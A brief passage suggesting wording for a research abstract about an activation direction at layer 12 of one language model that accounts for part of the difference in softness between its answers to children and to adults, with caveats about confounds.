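The abstract could then read: "In English conversations with one model, changing a direction at layer 12 removed 60% of the difference in softness between answers to children and adults. The direction also responds to talk of homework, and changes at nearby layers or along a second direction have similar effects."
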